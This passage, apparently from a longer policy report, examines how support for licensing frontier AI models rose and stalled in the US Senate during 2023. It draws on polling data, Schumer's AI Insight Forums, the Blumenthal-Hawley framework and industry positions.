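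| Dates in 2023 | Proposal | In favor | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 26–30 | Federal agency for AI, similar to the FDA | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| July 18–21 | Federal agency for AI | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| July 18–21 | License for producers of advanced models, with safety evaluations and independent audits | 64% | 13% | 23%, by subtraction |
| September 8–11 | Federal agency for AI | 62% | 38% | Not offered |

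The share in favor of an agency stayed between 55% and 62%. Opposition varied much more, from 14% (reported in The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*) when many people said they were unsure to about 40% when few or none did. Many people counted as opponents in January and September may have had no settled view, and the same is probably true of some supporters.

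The 64% support for licensing is weaker evidence than it looks. The proposal combined a license, safety evaluations and independent audits, so respondents who favored audits had to accept the license too. Few respondents could have known how a license would differ from registration, since the senators themselves mixed the two.

Republicans appear to have moved toward regulation during the year, with 36% favoring the agency in January and 54% in September. Part of the increase may come from the wording, because the January question mentioned the FDA, which many Republicans had come to distrust during the pandemic. Monmouth's January poll also included only about 220 Republicans. Fear of AI was less partisan. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken in the week before the hearing, 61% of Americans agreed that AI could threaten the future of humanity, including 70% of Trump's 2020 voters and 60% of Biden's,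 according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future*. Republican senators therefore had little to fear from their own voters if they backed regulation.

Politicians also had little to fear if they did nothing. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which wanted them to act, conceded in a press release that AI was less salient than other political issues. Public support does not explain the timing of the endorsements. A Harris poll for MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, had already found 82% of adults in favor of government regulation in November 2022, the month that ended with ChatGPT's release. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats still favored regulating AI in March 2026, long after OpenAI had stopped asking for a license.

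In the September poll, 68% of respondents supported breaking up the big AI companies, more than supported a federal agency. Yet Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, published the same week, did not include a breakup. Senators evidently chose among popular ideas for reasons other than popularity, one of which may have been that Altman and Smith had come to the Senate to support a license.

### How far agreement reached beyond the Judiciary Committee

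Schumer had begun work on AI before Altman testified. According to Akin Gump's *Senate Majority Leader Schumer Continues Push for AI Framework* (2023), he first announced the effort in April. On June 21, he presented his SAFE Innovation Framework at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability, and the framework treats innovation as the "north star". The prepared text, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, does not propose a license or a new agency.

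Schumer's plan was mostly about procedure. He thought ordinary hearings, with a few minutes of questions from each senator, were too slow for AI. He would instead bring developers, critics, workers and national security experts together in a series of AI Insight Forums, on subjects from copyright to "doomsday scenarios". Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Young and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, would help him lead the work. Schumer warned that "success is not guaranteed".

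More than 60 senators came to the first forum on September 13. They met behind closed doors with Altman, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and others, including labor and civil rights leaders. Each guest had three minutes to speak. Schumer then asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and said afterward that every guest had raised a hand.

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, attended and, according to Jalonick and O'Brien, spoke against requiring licenses. He and Altman could give the same answer to the question despite this disagreement. Schumer called the idea of a new agency "one of the biggest questions we have to answer". Musk wanted "a referee" and thought Congress would probably create an agency. Roll Call summed up the day in its headline, *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023).

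Supporters of licensing were not at the center of this process either. Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Warren, who with Graham had just proposed licensing the largest platforms, complained that senators had to "sit there and ask no questions", as Michigan Public (2023) reported. By September, most of the Senate was willing to discuss regulating AI, but support for licensing had not spread far beyond the Judiciary Committee.

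### Why agreement cost so little

Schumer's guests could all raise their hands because doing so had no consequences. The same was largely true for senators who supported licensing that year. Since no bill required a license for frontier models, a senator could support the idea without deciding whether GPT-4 needed one, whether a state could sue, or what would happen if the agency missed a deadline. Nobody had requested a specific sum either, so the idea did not compete with other spending.

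Supporters of licensing also did not have to say which companies it would hurt. Start-ups and open-source developers had the most to fear, and none of the three witnesses at the May hearing represented them. Altman left open the threshold above which developers would need a license. A bill would have had to set one, and the developers just above it would then have known that they were affected.

The opposition was scattered at first. IBM disagreed politely in May, Andreessen published his essay in June, and LeCun spoke out in October. In December 2023, IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance with dozens of other companies and universities to promote open development of AI. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million to support candidates who opposed strict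 AI rules. After that, a senator endorsing a license would have had to consider that the fund might support a challenger.

Both supporters of regulation and those worried about it could cite competition with China in 2023, so it did not force a choice either. Supporters said the United States had to write the rules before China did. Coons pointed out that China required its AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and he wanted to promote AI that strengthened open societies. Schumer warned in June that the Chinese government could "set the rules of the game". Those worried about regulation said it would slow American companies while Chinese ones continued. Blumenthal himself used this argument against a pause, and Altman had raised it with Welch.

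The proposals left out details that would have determined how much a license slowed American companies. A one-month review of a model that took a year to build would have made little difference to the race with China, but a four-year review, like the one for the Vogtle reactors, would have been disastrous. Because no proposal set a deadline, a senator could imagine a quick review and support both a license and American leadership. By 2025, when Cruz asked Altman about prior approval, the discussion was almost entirely about delay.

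### Doubts at the same hearing

Most of the objections that later divided people also came up at the May hearing, including Hawley's distrust of agencies and Kennedy's worry that Congress would regulate badly. When Marcus proposed a safety review like the FDA's, Kennedy praised him for being specific but added, "I'm not sure I agree with it." Hirono, who had trouble picturing a licensing scheme, said Congress would have to put a lot of thought into one.

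Durbin was not sure that Congress could respond quickly enough or with enough expertise, and he said the Senate was designed to "slow things down". Of the 13 senators who spoke, two argued for a license, three doubted it or preferred something else, and most of the others talked about different problems. Blumenthal said the licensing idea required "real hard decision making".

These doubts did little to hurt the case for licensing at the time, because senators who had them did not have to vote against anything. Hawley, the clearest example, endorsed a framework that called for an agency four months after he spoke against agencies. The framework's right to sue and conflict-of-interest rules answered part of his objection, and he could accept the rest because the oversight body had only been outlined.

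### When support was at its highest

Company support for licensing peaked in May, between Altman's testimony on the 16th and Microsoft's paper on the 25th. OpenAI endorsed licensing again in June, but with more qualifications. In September, Smith was more cautious in his written testimony than Microsoft had been in its paper.

Support in Congress peaked in the week of September 7 to 13, when Blumenthal and Hawley published the only bipartisan Senate outline that year to call for licensing frontier models, Smith praised it under oath, and most of the Senate attended Schumer's forum. The May hearing drew more attention to licensing than anything that followed, but no senator had yet put a licensing proposal for AI models in writing, so the companies had no specific proposal to endorse. The best choice for a single peak day is September 12, when Smith discussed the written framework with Blumenthal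 and Hawley.

Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) reported that the forum had strengthened the consensus in Washington for government action, but that immediate action remained unlikely and a partisan deadlock over the budget was approaching. On October 3, after a fight over the budget, the House removed its speaker, Kevin McCarthy, and could pass almost nothing for the next three weeks. The first federal rules on frontier training came from Biden's executive order of October 30 rather than from Congress, and they did not include a license.

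Schumer's group held nine forums by December and published its conclusions in May 2024. According to the transcript of Schumer's remarks, one participant at the first forum suggested spending $32 billion on AI innovation. The four senators adopted that figure as an annual goal for research outside defense, but they did not propose a license.
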